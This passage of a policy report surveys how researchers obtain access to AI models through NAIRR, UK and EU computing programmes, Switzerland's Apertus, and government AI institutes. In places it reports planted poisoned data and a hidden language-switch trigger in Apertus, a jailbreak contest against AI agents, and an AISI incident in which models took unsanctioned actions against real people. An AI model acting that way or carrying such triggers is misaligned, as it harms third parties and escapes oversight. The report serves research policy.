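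The pilot's priorities have also changed. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the pilot's original aim as supporting AI research in general and work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI in particular. By September 2025 the pilot was using six focus areas, one of which combines interpretability, security and trust with AI methods for scientific discovery. The others cover automation, sensitive data, simulations, open-source tools and workforce training. Safety research is still eligible, but it now competes with a much wider range of projects for the reviewers' attention.

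### The operations center

The pilot was due to end in early 2026, and NSF has since funded a permanent organisation to run NAIRR. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years to set up an operations center (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). San Diego will run the operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, whose staff helped run the pilot.

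The center will coordinate the agencies and companies that provide resources, build a single national website for NAIRR, train and support users, and set up a forum where users can say what they need. NSF calls it the "operational backbone" of NAIRR. Its funding comes to $7 million a year, a small fraction of the federal budget that the task force had proposed for NAIRR. The stated purpose of the money is organisation, services and coordination, so the donated credits and the computers have to come from elsewhere.

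The center will probably make model access easier to request but not deeper. A better website and more staff could shorten the wait, and researchers can use the forum to say that prompting a model isn't enough. The center will also deal with the companies continuously, so it would be the natural body to ask them for deeper access. But its published duties don't include negotiating access to the internals of closed models or settling disputes between researchers and providers, and each company still decides what access to give.

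The programme's name may also be changing. *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, November 2026) expands NAIRR as the "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing". This probably follows an executive order of 29 September under which, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*, the agency is adopting the term "super intelligence" in its communications. *Super Intelligence* still lists the programme as the National AI Research Resource Pilot.

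### What the pilot shows about brokering access

The pilot's main achievement as a broker was getting competing developers to join one public programme. Researchers could apply for resources from several companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, with one short form. Antypas counts the partnership with industry as one of the pilot's lessons, because it produced a richer range of resources than public money alone would have, and reports that keeping it working took constant contact with partners and users. Proponents of a clearinghouse for model access can cite NAIRR as evidence that a government agency can run the applications and reviews.

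NAIRR's allocation of donated model access is weaker evidence that developers will accept a broker's judgement on anything they consider risky. The companies gave away small amounts of a product they already sold to the public, and OpenAI and Anthropic restricted the uses in advance, so they faced little more risk than they do with ordinary customers. Developers can also give such access directly. OpenAI planned to start its own programme with 10,000 academics, while NAIRR had reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years with all its resources combined. Some critics also argue that a public programme built on donations entrenches the large companies that donate.

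Defenders of NAIRR could argue that most scientists want to use models rather than study them, and that prompts are enough for much of the research on models, as several of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said. This is a fair defence of what NSF set out to do. Independent review also matters when a developer would rather not deal with a particular researcher. But the developer's permission is seldom the obstacle to black-box access, which anyone with a credit card can buy, and researchers most need a broker for access that developers won't sell.

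None of the pledges on NSF's list for the pilot covers a closed model's activations, a version with weaker safeguards, or a model that outsiders could test before its release. No developer on the list pledged to keep a version of its model available until a study ends, or to leave a researcher's account open if the prompts look like misuse.

NSF has some of what it would need to arrange deeper access to closed models. It funds NDIF, and NAIRR already works with companies that keep their models closed. If one of them ran NDIF's software on its own machines, as NDIF's developers have suggested, NAIRR's reviewers could choose who uses it. NAIRR also has experience with material that its owners can't release. Its NAIRR Secure component explores protected computing for controlled data such as medical records, and the non-profit OpenMined contributes privacy software to the pilot. NSF describes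 this work as a way to protect data and doesn't mention closed weights.

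## Public research infrastructure outside the United States

Companies own the closed models that researchers use through NAIRR, and they can stop donating access. Advocates of public infrastructure, who are influential in Europe, would rather spend public money on computers and on models that public institutions train. In *Apertus 1.5*, the report on Switzerland's public language model, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) argue that language models are becoming infrastructure and that building them in the open is the alternative to depending on a few providers. In hpc-ch's *Apertus*, Joshua Tan, who maintains a service for running public models, compares such models to highways, water and electricity.

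As with NDIF, no developer can withdraw the models, and researchers can see their internals. Xu and colleagues add that running models themselves gives institutions the expertise to teach the next generation of engineers. But a public body has to buy the machines up front, keep replacing them and hire people to run them, and this doesn't give it access to closed models.

Four European programmes follow this approach to different degrees.

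| Programme | What public money funds | Who may apply | Models within reach | Depth | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | Two supercomputers | UK-based researchers and companies | Open models that the team brings | Full internals | None offered |
| EuroHPC AI Factories | Supercomputers and support staff | Researchers in the EU and associated countries | Open models that the team brings | Full internals | None offered |
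| RAISE (EU) | Pilot projects and computing time | For Google's tools, researchers with RAISE funding | Donated tools for science | Use of the tools | Yes, as donations |
| Alps and Apertus (Switzerland) | A supercomputer and a public model | Holders of projects on Alps; anyone can download Apertus | Apertus and other open models | Full internals, plus training data and checkpoints for Apertus | None offered |

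### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Zenith in Cambridge. Zenith replaced an older machine, Dawn, in October 2026, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a call from UKRI, the country's public research funder. The government expects to have invested more than £350 million in the two clusters by 2030. It has committed another £1 billion to multiply public computing capacity by 20.

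The Gateway route, the simplest way to get access, gives a UK-based team up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. That would keep four GPUs running continuously throughout, which is plenty for the university team's deception probe on a model with 70 billion weights. Staff do a light review of proposals, sort them into tiers, and choose by lottery within a tier when they can't fund all of it. UKRI aims to give successful applicants access about a month after they apply. As with NAIRR, the award doesn't cover salaries.

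Training takes much more computing than probing. The main stages of extra training that turned the smaller Apertus 1.0 model into version 1.5 used about 225,000 hours on the same type of chip, which only a large award would cover. In summer 2026 the UK government's *AI open access call* offered 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million. Each applicant had to review up to five other applicants' proposals, and the government could pause projects when urgent national work needed the machine.

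AI safety wasn't among the call's six priority areas, which included fusion energy, medical research and quantum technology. A safety team could have applied under "AI for scientific discovery", which covers new algorithms and software tools. The Gateway route is a better fit, because its suggested topics include algorithms that resist attacks and whose decisions can be explained. But its reviewers ask how a project supports the government's industrial strategy or other policy priorities, so researchers studying how models deceive have to justify their work to people who are mostly looking for economic benefit.

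The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) supplies computing but no models, so researchers bring their own copy of an open model and get white-box access to it. Its partner companies, AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia, all supply hardware, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource*. The UK deals with developers of closed models through a separate body, the AI Security Institute. AIRR has also tried buying commercial computing capacity. The UK government's *Cloud access call* offered about 20 projects up to £400,000 each in cloud credits, but only small and medium-sized businesses could apply.

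### EuroHPC and the RAISE pledges

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools money from the EU and participating countries to build supercomputers. By April 2026 it had procured 12 of them and was overseeing 19 AI Factories, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). An AI Factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help people use it.

Academic researchers can apply for six months of free access under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). Experts review proposals after each cut-off date, and the 2026 cut-offs fall roughly every two months. Successful teams can start using a machine within a month of the cut-off, so a team that just misses one could wait about three months. This is slower than the Gateway route and similar to NAIRR.

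As in the UK, the team brings an open model and can read and change its internals. One of the machines, LUMI, also has a service called Aitta that runs models for any LUMI user who sends it prompts. Aitta handles the loading and scheduling, but a team that wants to train a probe would have to run the model on its own allocation.

The EU's newer programme is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, a "virtual institute" that the European Commission launched in November 2025. Its pilot phase has €107 million, according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*, and was still under way in August 2026. RAISE covers both the use of AI in science and the science of AI itself, so the deception study would fall within its remit.

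€600 million from the EU's Horizon Europe research programme will also pay for RAISE's time on AI gigafactories, much larger computing centres that have yet to be built. EuroHPC is still choosing the consortia that will build and run them, and the last deadline in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) is in February 2027. Public bodies will buy time on the centres, so Europe's largest planned investment is also a purchase of access, though to computers rather than to a particular company's model.

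RAISE has also begun to broker access to closed models. In October 2026 the Commission invited companies and foundations to pledge resources for researchers, such as access to advanced models. Mistral, Nvidia and Google DeepMind were among the first to pledge (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026). Google offered its models to 200 researchers, whom the Commission will choose from people with RAISE funding (trend.at, *Google stellt seine KI europäischen Forschern zur Verfügung*, 2026). The offer includes $3 million in computing credits, an average of $15,000 per researcher, according to *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* (2026) in The News International.

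The arrangement resembles NAIRR's. The tools listed on trend.at include AlphaFold 3 for proteins, AlphaGenome for DNA and WeatherNext for weather forecasts. Biologists and climate scientists will find them useful, but the deception team needs a general-purpose language model so that it can compare the model's answers with its activations.

### A deception study on Alps

Switzerland has gone furthest, because its public institutions have trained a model as well as bought a supercomputer. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. They released the first version in September 2025 and Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, both with 8 billion and 70 billion parameter models.

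If the deception team works at a Swiss university and already has a project on Alps, it could start with the service described in CSCS's *LLM Inference API Service*, which answers prompts in exchange for part of the project's computing time. CSCS doesn't record the prompts or replies, so no developer can watch the study or suspend the team's account. The service runs Apertus 1.5 and a few stronger open-weight models, including GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemma 4.

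This is fairly limited black-box access. Most of the Apertus developers' benchmarks need the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, and Xu and colleagues report that their gateway doesn't expose the function that supplies them. The list of models also changes. CSCS removed Apertus 1.0 from the service in October 2026, three months after releasing its successor. A team in the middle of an experiment would have lost access to it through the service but could have run the same weights itself.

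The team would do this for the probe. The larger model takes up 132 GB, so it fits on two GPUs with 80 GB each. The team can then run its whole probe experiment, including the test of suppressing the signal. Other researchers have already run similar experiments on Apertus. In one, simple probes detected when the 8-billion-weight model was about to collapse into repetition. In another, suppressing the activations associated with a widely spoken language worsened translation into a related but less widely spoken one, such as Galician.

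Much of this would also be possible with Llama on NDIF, but Apertus's developers also publish a copy of the model from each stage of training. The 8-billion-weight version has five copies, from the base model through several rounds of further training to the final release. If the deception signal appears in the third copy but not in the second, the team knows which round of training produced it.

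Earlier copies of Apertus also help researchers avoid refusals. Xu and colleagues tested Apertus on prompts that sound harmful but are mostly harmless. The smaller model refused 3.6% of them after its first round of instruction training and 81.5% after the later alignment stages. The final model might well reject an experiment that asks it to lie, but the team can switch to the earlier copy, which would answer most such requests, without asking anyone for a version with weaker safeguards. The developers also removed the refusals from each candidate model before release and gave outside evaluators access to the results.

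Access to training data makes a different kind of study possible. When Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained the first version of Apertus, they planted a small number of harmless "poisoned" documents in its training data for research. Some contained false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each fact. Others were meant to teach the model to answer an English question in German whenever a certain string of characters appeared. For these, they used 50 conversations, each included twice, in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They published all the planted documents.

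Researchers testing a method for finding hidden behaviour usually have to plant the behaviour in a finished model first. With Apertus, the attempt to plant it took place during ordinary large-scale training, and researchers can look up exactly what the training data contained. Apertus 1.5 continued from the first version's weights, so the team could also test whether the German trigger took hold and whether it survived trillions of tokens of further training.

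Researchers also need access to training data to answer some questions about a model's false statements. Apertus 1.5 sometimes claims that another company created it. Xu and colleagues checked their later-stage training data and found nothing that would teach the model another identity. They suspect the cause is text from other models that got into the web data or the example answers. Outsiders could observe the same error in a closed model but could not search its training data for the cause.

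### How far Apertus trails other models

The main weakness of this approach is the quality of the public model. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions on which guessing earns 25%, the larger Apertus 1.5 model, with 70 billion weights, scored 32.1%. Gemma 4 31B, which has fewer than half as many weights, scored 72.1%. K2-V2, which is the same size as Apertus and also has public training data, scored 54.2%, so openness doesn't account for the gap. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, Apertus 1.5 70B scored 21.7% with its reasoning mode on, while the smaller and equally open OLMo 3.1 32B Think scored 78.8%.

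These gaps would affect the deception study because the team needs questions that the model can reliably answer to tell deception from error. In one test of short factual questions, Apertus 1.5 70B answered 23% correctly and made up an answer to about 60%. Most of its false statements would be plain errors, and the team would have to discard many questions before starting.

The team couldn't study some forms of deception because Apertus 1.5 can't reason and use tools together. Safety researchers worry about agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, and about whether an agent's written reasoning matches what it does. When Xu and colleagues forced the model to reason, it stopped calling tools, and they say they didn't design this release for agentic use. Further training could teach it to do both, but would produce a new model with a different training history.

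The Apertus team says it isn't trying to match the leading companies. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in CSCS (2026) that the aim is a trustworthy, transparent base for other organisations to build on. That suits the canton of Ticino, which uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider, but it doesn't help a safety researcher who wants to know how the strongest models behave.

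Xu and colleagues argue that some studies need a model whose behaviour is fixed and documented, and that copies saved during training let researchers see when an unsafe behaviour forms, which nobody can learn from the finished model alone. As with the open models on NDIF, the methods may carry over to stronger models even if the findings don't.

The evidence on whether methods carry over from one model to another is mixed. Researchers trained probes to detect made-up answers on the smaller Apertus model, and the probes failed, although the same kind had worked on Llama 3.1 8B. Activations in Apertus grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. Once the researchers corrected for this, the probe scored 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The method worked only after someone with full access to the model's internals had found the problem. A closed model might have a similar problem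 that outsiders couldn't diagnose.

Alps is probably best used to study several models together. The team could trace how a deception signal develops in Apertus, where it has the data and every stage of training, and then look for the same signal in GLM-5.3 or another strong open-weight model, where it has only the weights. This would give some evidence about whether the finding holds as models improve, but only indirect evidence about closed models.

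Supporters also hope to narrow the gap. Public AI, which runs Apertus for users abroad, expects Apertus 2 within "months, not years" (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). It also promotes an "Airbus for AI", a frontier laboratory that European and other governments would assemble from national laboratories and leading domestic companies. Progress so far has been uneven. Between the first version and 1.5, the larger Apertus model's score rose from 34.4% to 64.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, but by only four points on GPQA.

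Building a national model requires, among other things, a lot of computing. The Apertus 1.5 project received an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours, more than the UK offered to all applicants in its summer call combined. Matching the leading open-weight models would presumably take much more, and hours spent on a national model are unavailable to researchers who want to study existing models.

### Researchers without a route

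Most of these programmes serve their own region. AIRR projects have to take place in the UK, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, and the CSCS service is for teams with a project at CSCS. EuroHPC has the widest eligibility. EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories for the machines it acquired before 2020, including the UK, Switzerland, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine. Tunisia is the only African country on the list, which includes no countries from Latin America, South Asia or East Asia.

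NAIRR and NDIF require US ties, so a researcher in Nairobi or Lima without a partner abroad qualifies for none of these services. Some other governments, including India's and Canada's, have their own computing programmes, but many have nothing comparable.

These researchers can use open models even when they can't get access to the computers. Anyone who accepts the acceptable-use policy can download Apertus without having a research plan reviewed. The smaller model takes up about 16 GB, so a laboratory with one good GPU could carry out most of the deception study on it. One of the companies that tested Apertus before release compressed the larger model to fit on a single 96 GB GPU, with some loss of precision. A researcher with no GPU can still use Apertus through Public AI's website, where the smaller model needs no login, but can only send prompts and read the answers.

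## Government AI institutes as conduits

Developers let two government institutes test closed models before release, which none of the public programmes described so far can arrange for researchers. The UK founded what is now its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and took its present name in June 2025.

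An institute that passed some of this access on to outside researchers would be a conduit. This differs from testing, although both let someone outside the developer use the model. If AISI tests a model for deception, a university team that needs to run its own probe can still only read the report. There is plenty of evidence that the institutes test models, but very little that they pass access on to anyone outside government.

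### The case for a government institute

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Outside researchers rarely get such versions, so a model's refusals can stop their experiments.

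Governments also have information that most researchers aren't allowed to see. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult and which facts are secret. For this reason, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023, before the institute was renamed) argued that only governments can run evaluations related to national security. Institute staff can hold security clearances, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments.

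The UK institute isn't a regulator and doesn't decide whether a company may release a model. That limits its power but probably makes developers more willing to cooperate. Developers also get expert testing from the institute. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers to demand access, but developers are reluctant to give it any because it is a regulator, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

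In the 2023 paper, the UK government noted that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what developers tell one another. It suggested that the institute could be a trusted "intermediary" for information, such as test results that companies, regulators or other governments ought to see. A conduit would extend this role to the models themselves. The institute is a plausible candidate because it doesn't compete with developers or depend on their donations for its budget. The deception study would also suit it, because the paper listed a model's ability to deceive its human operators among the subjects for early evaluations.

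### What outside researchers receive

For the deception team to benefit, an institute would have to choose the team, persuade the developer to accept it and give it somewhere secure to work. The institutes work with outsiders through grants, contracts, joint exercises and staff exchanges, any of which might lead to such an arrangement.

Grants have given researchers money and computing time. The UK institute's first scheme, in 2024, offered up to £200,000 per project for research on AI's risks to society. Its Alignment Project, which began in 2025, offered up to £1 million per project, along with cloud computing from Amazon. With such a grant, the deception team could rent GPUs and study an open model in depth, but it would still have to ask OpenAI or Anthropic directly for access to a closed model's internals. In the United States, researchers get this kind of support mainly from NSF and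 NAIRR.

Contractors get more direct access, because a company can't test a model without using it. In 2023, the UK taskforce that became the institute brought in outside organisations, including the security company Trail of Bits. But contractors work on the institute's questions and to its timetable, and they may not be free to publish what they find. A university team that took such a contract would gain access to a model but probably lose control of its study. Some evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, have instead made arrangements directly with developers.

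Joint exercises give people from outside an institute access to closed models, but most of those people work for governments. CAISI chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the initial members as the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health, with no universities. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The Department of Energy brought ten of its national laboratories, whose scientists are the closest the taskforce has to outside researchers.

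In international exercises, too, larger groups have tested less secret models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes together tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. For a larger exercise that year with institutes from other countries, they used Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download.

The clearest exception was a public contest that the security company Gray Swan and the UK institute held in 2025. Volunteers made about 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. Some of the agents ran on closed models, so the volunteers did get access to those models, but they could only send prompts and read replies. That kind of access works well for finding weaknesses in safeguards but doesn't help anyone who wants to train a probe.

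Staff exchanges probably offer the deepest access, but to the fewest people. Once cleared, a researcher who joins an institute for a year can use the same models as its staff, and loses that access on leaving. In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed to explore exchanges between their institutes, which would move people who already had access from one government to the other. A university team would have to send a member to work for the institute as a government employee for the length of the study.

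The EU's AI Act comes closer to creating a true conduit. RUSI points out that the act lets the AI Office require access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it on the office's behalf. An academic could therefore gain access to a closed model without being chosen by the developer. But the academic would be carrying out the office's evaluation, and the act gives researchers no right to propose their own.

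### The gate in 2026

In 2026 the US government took a much larger part in deciding who could use the newest models. On 5 May, NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements with CAISI covering tests before and after release, as well as "targeted research". CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, says the earlier agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI and didn't provide for public transparency about the testing. NIST said that evaluators from across government could take part in CAISI's work, but didn't mention evaluators from outside government.

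President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 four weeks later, on 2 June. The order, which is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a voluntary procedure for models with advanced hacking abilities:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
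3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models. It requires the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to design the procedure in consultation with NIST, but it doesn't name CAISI, which had been testing developers' models.

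The Congressional Research Service saw several ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, the threshold could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the problem. These weaknesses concern the government's own testing, and the order has no provision for outside researchers to use a model during the 30 days.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government went beyond a voluntary scheme. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, under export control powers, telling it to suspend access for "any foreign national" to Fable 5, which it had launched on 9 June, and the related Mythos 5. According to RUSI, this covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The dispute was partly over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which the government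 thought adversaries could exploit. Anthropic found the rule too hard to apply customer by customer, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic restored access at the end of June, after weeks of negotiation. Until then, a university group using either model would have had to stop work, whatever it was studying. Even if the company had been able to apply the letter narrowly, a group in Boston with one French doctoral student would have had to exclude that student. A conduit could not have helped, because the restriction applied to anyone who wasn't American, including the staff of the UK institute.

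The July reports that the White House was deciding who could use new models rely on unnamed sources who spoke to CNBC. ChinaTechNews republished CNBC's account in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied the reports, saying that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be partly true, since a company that has just had two models blocked may feel pressure to comply with a request. RUSI similarly describes the June letter as a reminder that the government can also order companies to provide what it asks them to offer.

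Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary procedure. The government hasn't published the resulting framework, so researchers can't tell whether any of them could qualify as partners. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the administration as working with companies on secret safety measures, and lawmakers as attacking its "ad-hoc" strategy.

### The UK institute loses access and regains it

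The effect on Britain became visible in September. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic didn't give the UK institute its new Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time the company had left it out of such testing. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

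On 22 September, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, adding, "Because they're American companies and this has been our policy".

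This was a greater loss to the UK institute than the delay suggests. Pre-deployment access lets a tester warn the developer before release, while there is still time to change the model. Once the model is on sale, anyone can buy ordinary access to it, presumably including the British government.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the British institute could again have unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The evidence for the reversal is thinner than for the original request, because it comes from one newspaper and neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI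 models*, 2026).

The institute's next major report supports the Telegraph's account, though only for OpenAI. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests of both models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't arrange. It covers no Anthropic or Google models, but the institute expects to test other laboratories' models in future. The omission doesn't show that the other companies refused. Anthropic was evidently still working with the institute in late October, when the two published separate investigations of the same incident on the same day.

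The two institutes began the year with similar relationships to American developers, but by September the UK institute was waiting for the US government. It depended on American companies, and the US government had changed its mind, although the UK had not broken an agreement or leaked a model. A British researcher who relied on AISI as a conduit would have been in an even weaker position, because the developer, the institute or the US government could each have ended their access.

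### Who counts as a trusted partner

In the executive order, the purpose of early access for "trusted partners" is to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", so the term may not cover university laboratories, even careful ones. In a related passage, Trump told agencies to help state and local authorities and infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations would use a model to find and fix holes in their own software before attackers with similar models found them.

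Developers had already been choosing partners on much the same basis. Anthropic released its first Mythos model to a small group through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Both were for cyber defence and often included large business customers.

A university's computer security group might fit this description, but the deception team wouldn't, because it has no infrastructure to protect. Even if the government made an exception, the team would probably receive the same access as a bank, which would let it prompt the model but not read its activations. RUSI also reports that some security researchers in developers' existing programmes don't understand what kind of access they have or how much freedom they have to test the model.

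RUSI divides the people who want access into governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders. The executive order provides for governments and defenders but not for independent evaluators, whose job is to check a model's safety for everyone else. Its passage on covered models mentions researchers once, as people with whom agencies may share the results of their classified tests "as appropriate".

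The order also created an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The administration launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. One of CNBC's unnamed sources said that it would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models. The word "clearinghouse" could easily mislead someone looking for research access, because nothing in the order requires Gold Eagle to assess research proposals like the deception team's.

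### The security defence

Defenders of limiting access to a small circle can point to the newest models' ability to break into computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, the two OpenAI models were breaking into Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every attempt. The versions AISI tested had no cyber safeguards.

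On this view, a short delay for researchers is reasonable because hospitals and banks that have a model for a month before everyone else can repair flaws that attackers would otherwise find first. Each additional team with early access also gives foreign intelligence services more accounts and laptops to attack. Researchers lose only a few weeks by waiting, while the theft of a model could not be undone.

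Geoffrey Irving, formerly the UK institute's chief scientist, said in October that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models, as Butcher reported. If the companies can't protect the weights on their own machines, it makes sense not to create more copies. But keeping researchers out would do little to prevent theft from the developer, and a researcher who sends code to the developer's servers doesn't need a copy.

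Government custody has its own risks. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The UK institute had already suffered a serious accident in which the danger came from the models.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a capture-the-flag challenge, a test of hacking ability in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, which involved several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs to Mythos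 5, out of 43 with that model.

This is fairly strong evidence that a model isn't safe just because a government holds it. If an institute admitted outside researchers, more people would set up more experiments of this kind, each of which could repeat the mistake.

But few university departments could have handled the incident as the institute did. Its staff contained it within about an hour of discovering it and published a report a week later. Open internet access, previously standard in the institute's cyber testing, has since ended. Anthropic reviewed the records of all nine Mythos 5 runs to find out why the model had behaved as it did. A conduit would need this kind of monitoring and a rule that experiments run offline unless there is a good reason to allow internet access.

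The security argument is strongest for unreleased models with their hacking safeguards removed. It is a weaker justification for the September request, which kept models from an allied government's testers, who had handled such models for years. If the worry was that American systems needed repairs first, that could justify a delay of some weeks. The official's other reason, that the developers are American, sets no obvious limit on the delay.

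It is weaker again for the deception study. The university team doesn't need a model that can attack a network. It could work on a model already on sale, leave the cyber safeguards in place and send its code to the developer to run, as Shevlane suggested. An institute could vet the team's members, ask the developer for the model's internals and have cleared staff check what leaves the server. The UK institute already funds outside research and has working relationships with the main developers, so it could start with a handful of grant holders. It would first need agreements that name outside researchers as permitted users, and some assurance that Washington wouldn't suspend those agreements halfway through a project.

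## Proposals for a national or international access clearinghouse

If the UK institute passed access on to outside researchers, it would do so alongside its own testing. An access clearinghouse would exist only to arrange access. The university team studying deception would send one request to one body, which would check the team's members, judge the project and deal with every developer whose model the team needs. Clearinghouses of this kind exist only as proposals. (The US government's "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" of 2026 coordinates repairs to software flaws, not research access.)

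### The case for one body

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, found that only three of the six developers it examined, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, ran programmes that gave researchers subsidised access. OpenAI took four to six weeks to decide and didn't reply to applicants it rejected. Anthropic reviewed applications on the first Monday of each month and offered $1,000 of credits, but didn't exempt researchers from its usage rules. Cohere published no timetable. A team comparing deception in all three companies' models would have had to apply separately to each company it hoped to study.

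Applicants also couldn't see how the companies chose among them. Harrington and Vermeulen cite work by Longpre and colleagues, who found a strong impression that contacts at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances. OpenAI acknowledged that the outsiders who tested GPT-4 before its release were skewed towards English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain.

With a clearinghouse, a research team would apply once, and developers would share one check of its members instead of each doing their own. The same rules would bind every developer, so none could admit only friendly researchers. These rules would also remove a disadvantage of openness, since a company that lets critics in today may face findings that its more secretive rivals avoid.

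The idea has had some official support. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, saw a role for government in arranging access for researchers and other independent evaluators. Its *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) reports that respondents to a government consultation named lack of access as one of the chief barriers to holding AI developers accountable.

### The published designs

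Most published designs are for auditors, who test a model for agreed risks and report whether it is safe enough. The deception team would choose its own question and might not know what the answer meant for the model's safety. Harrington and Vermeulen's design is the main one that would serve such a team.

Harrington and Vermeulen argue that developers shouldn't make the final decision about which researchers get access. An independent body would select researchers, distribute subsidised credits and authorise deeper access, for example through a special API for research. Because there are few experts to staff it, they would attach it to an existing organisation. In the United States they favour NSF, which already reviews applications for NAIRR. They also consider the EU's AI Office, which would need more staff, and the UK institute. Developers could join voluntarily at first, but some had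 been reluctant to work with the UK institute, so Harrington and Vermeulen think a law may be necessary.

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most developed international design, a consortium that would stand between developers, evaluators and governments. It would set standards, certify evaluators and decide which of them tested each frontier model. Organisations without a conflict of interest could be active members, who make decisions, and developers could be passive members. University researchers would mostly be a reserve that the consortium could call on when certified evaluators had too much work.

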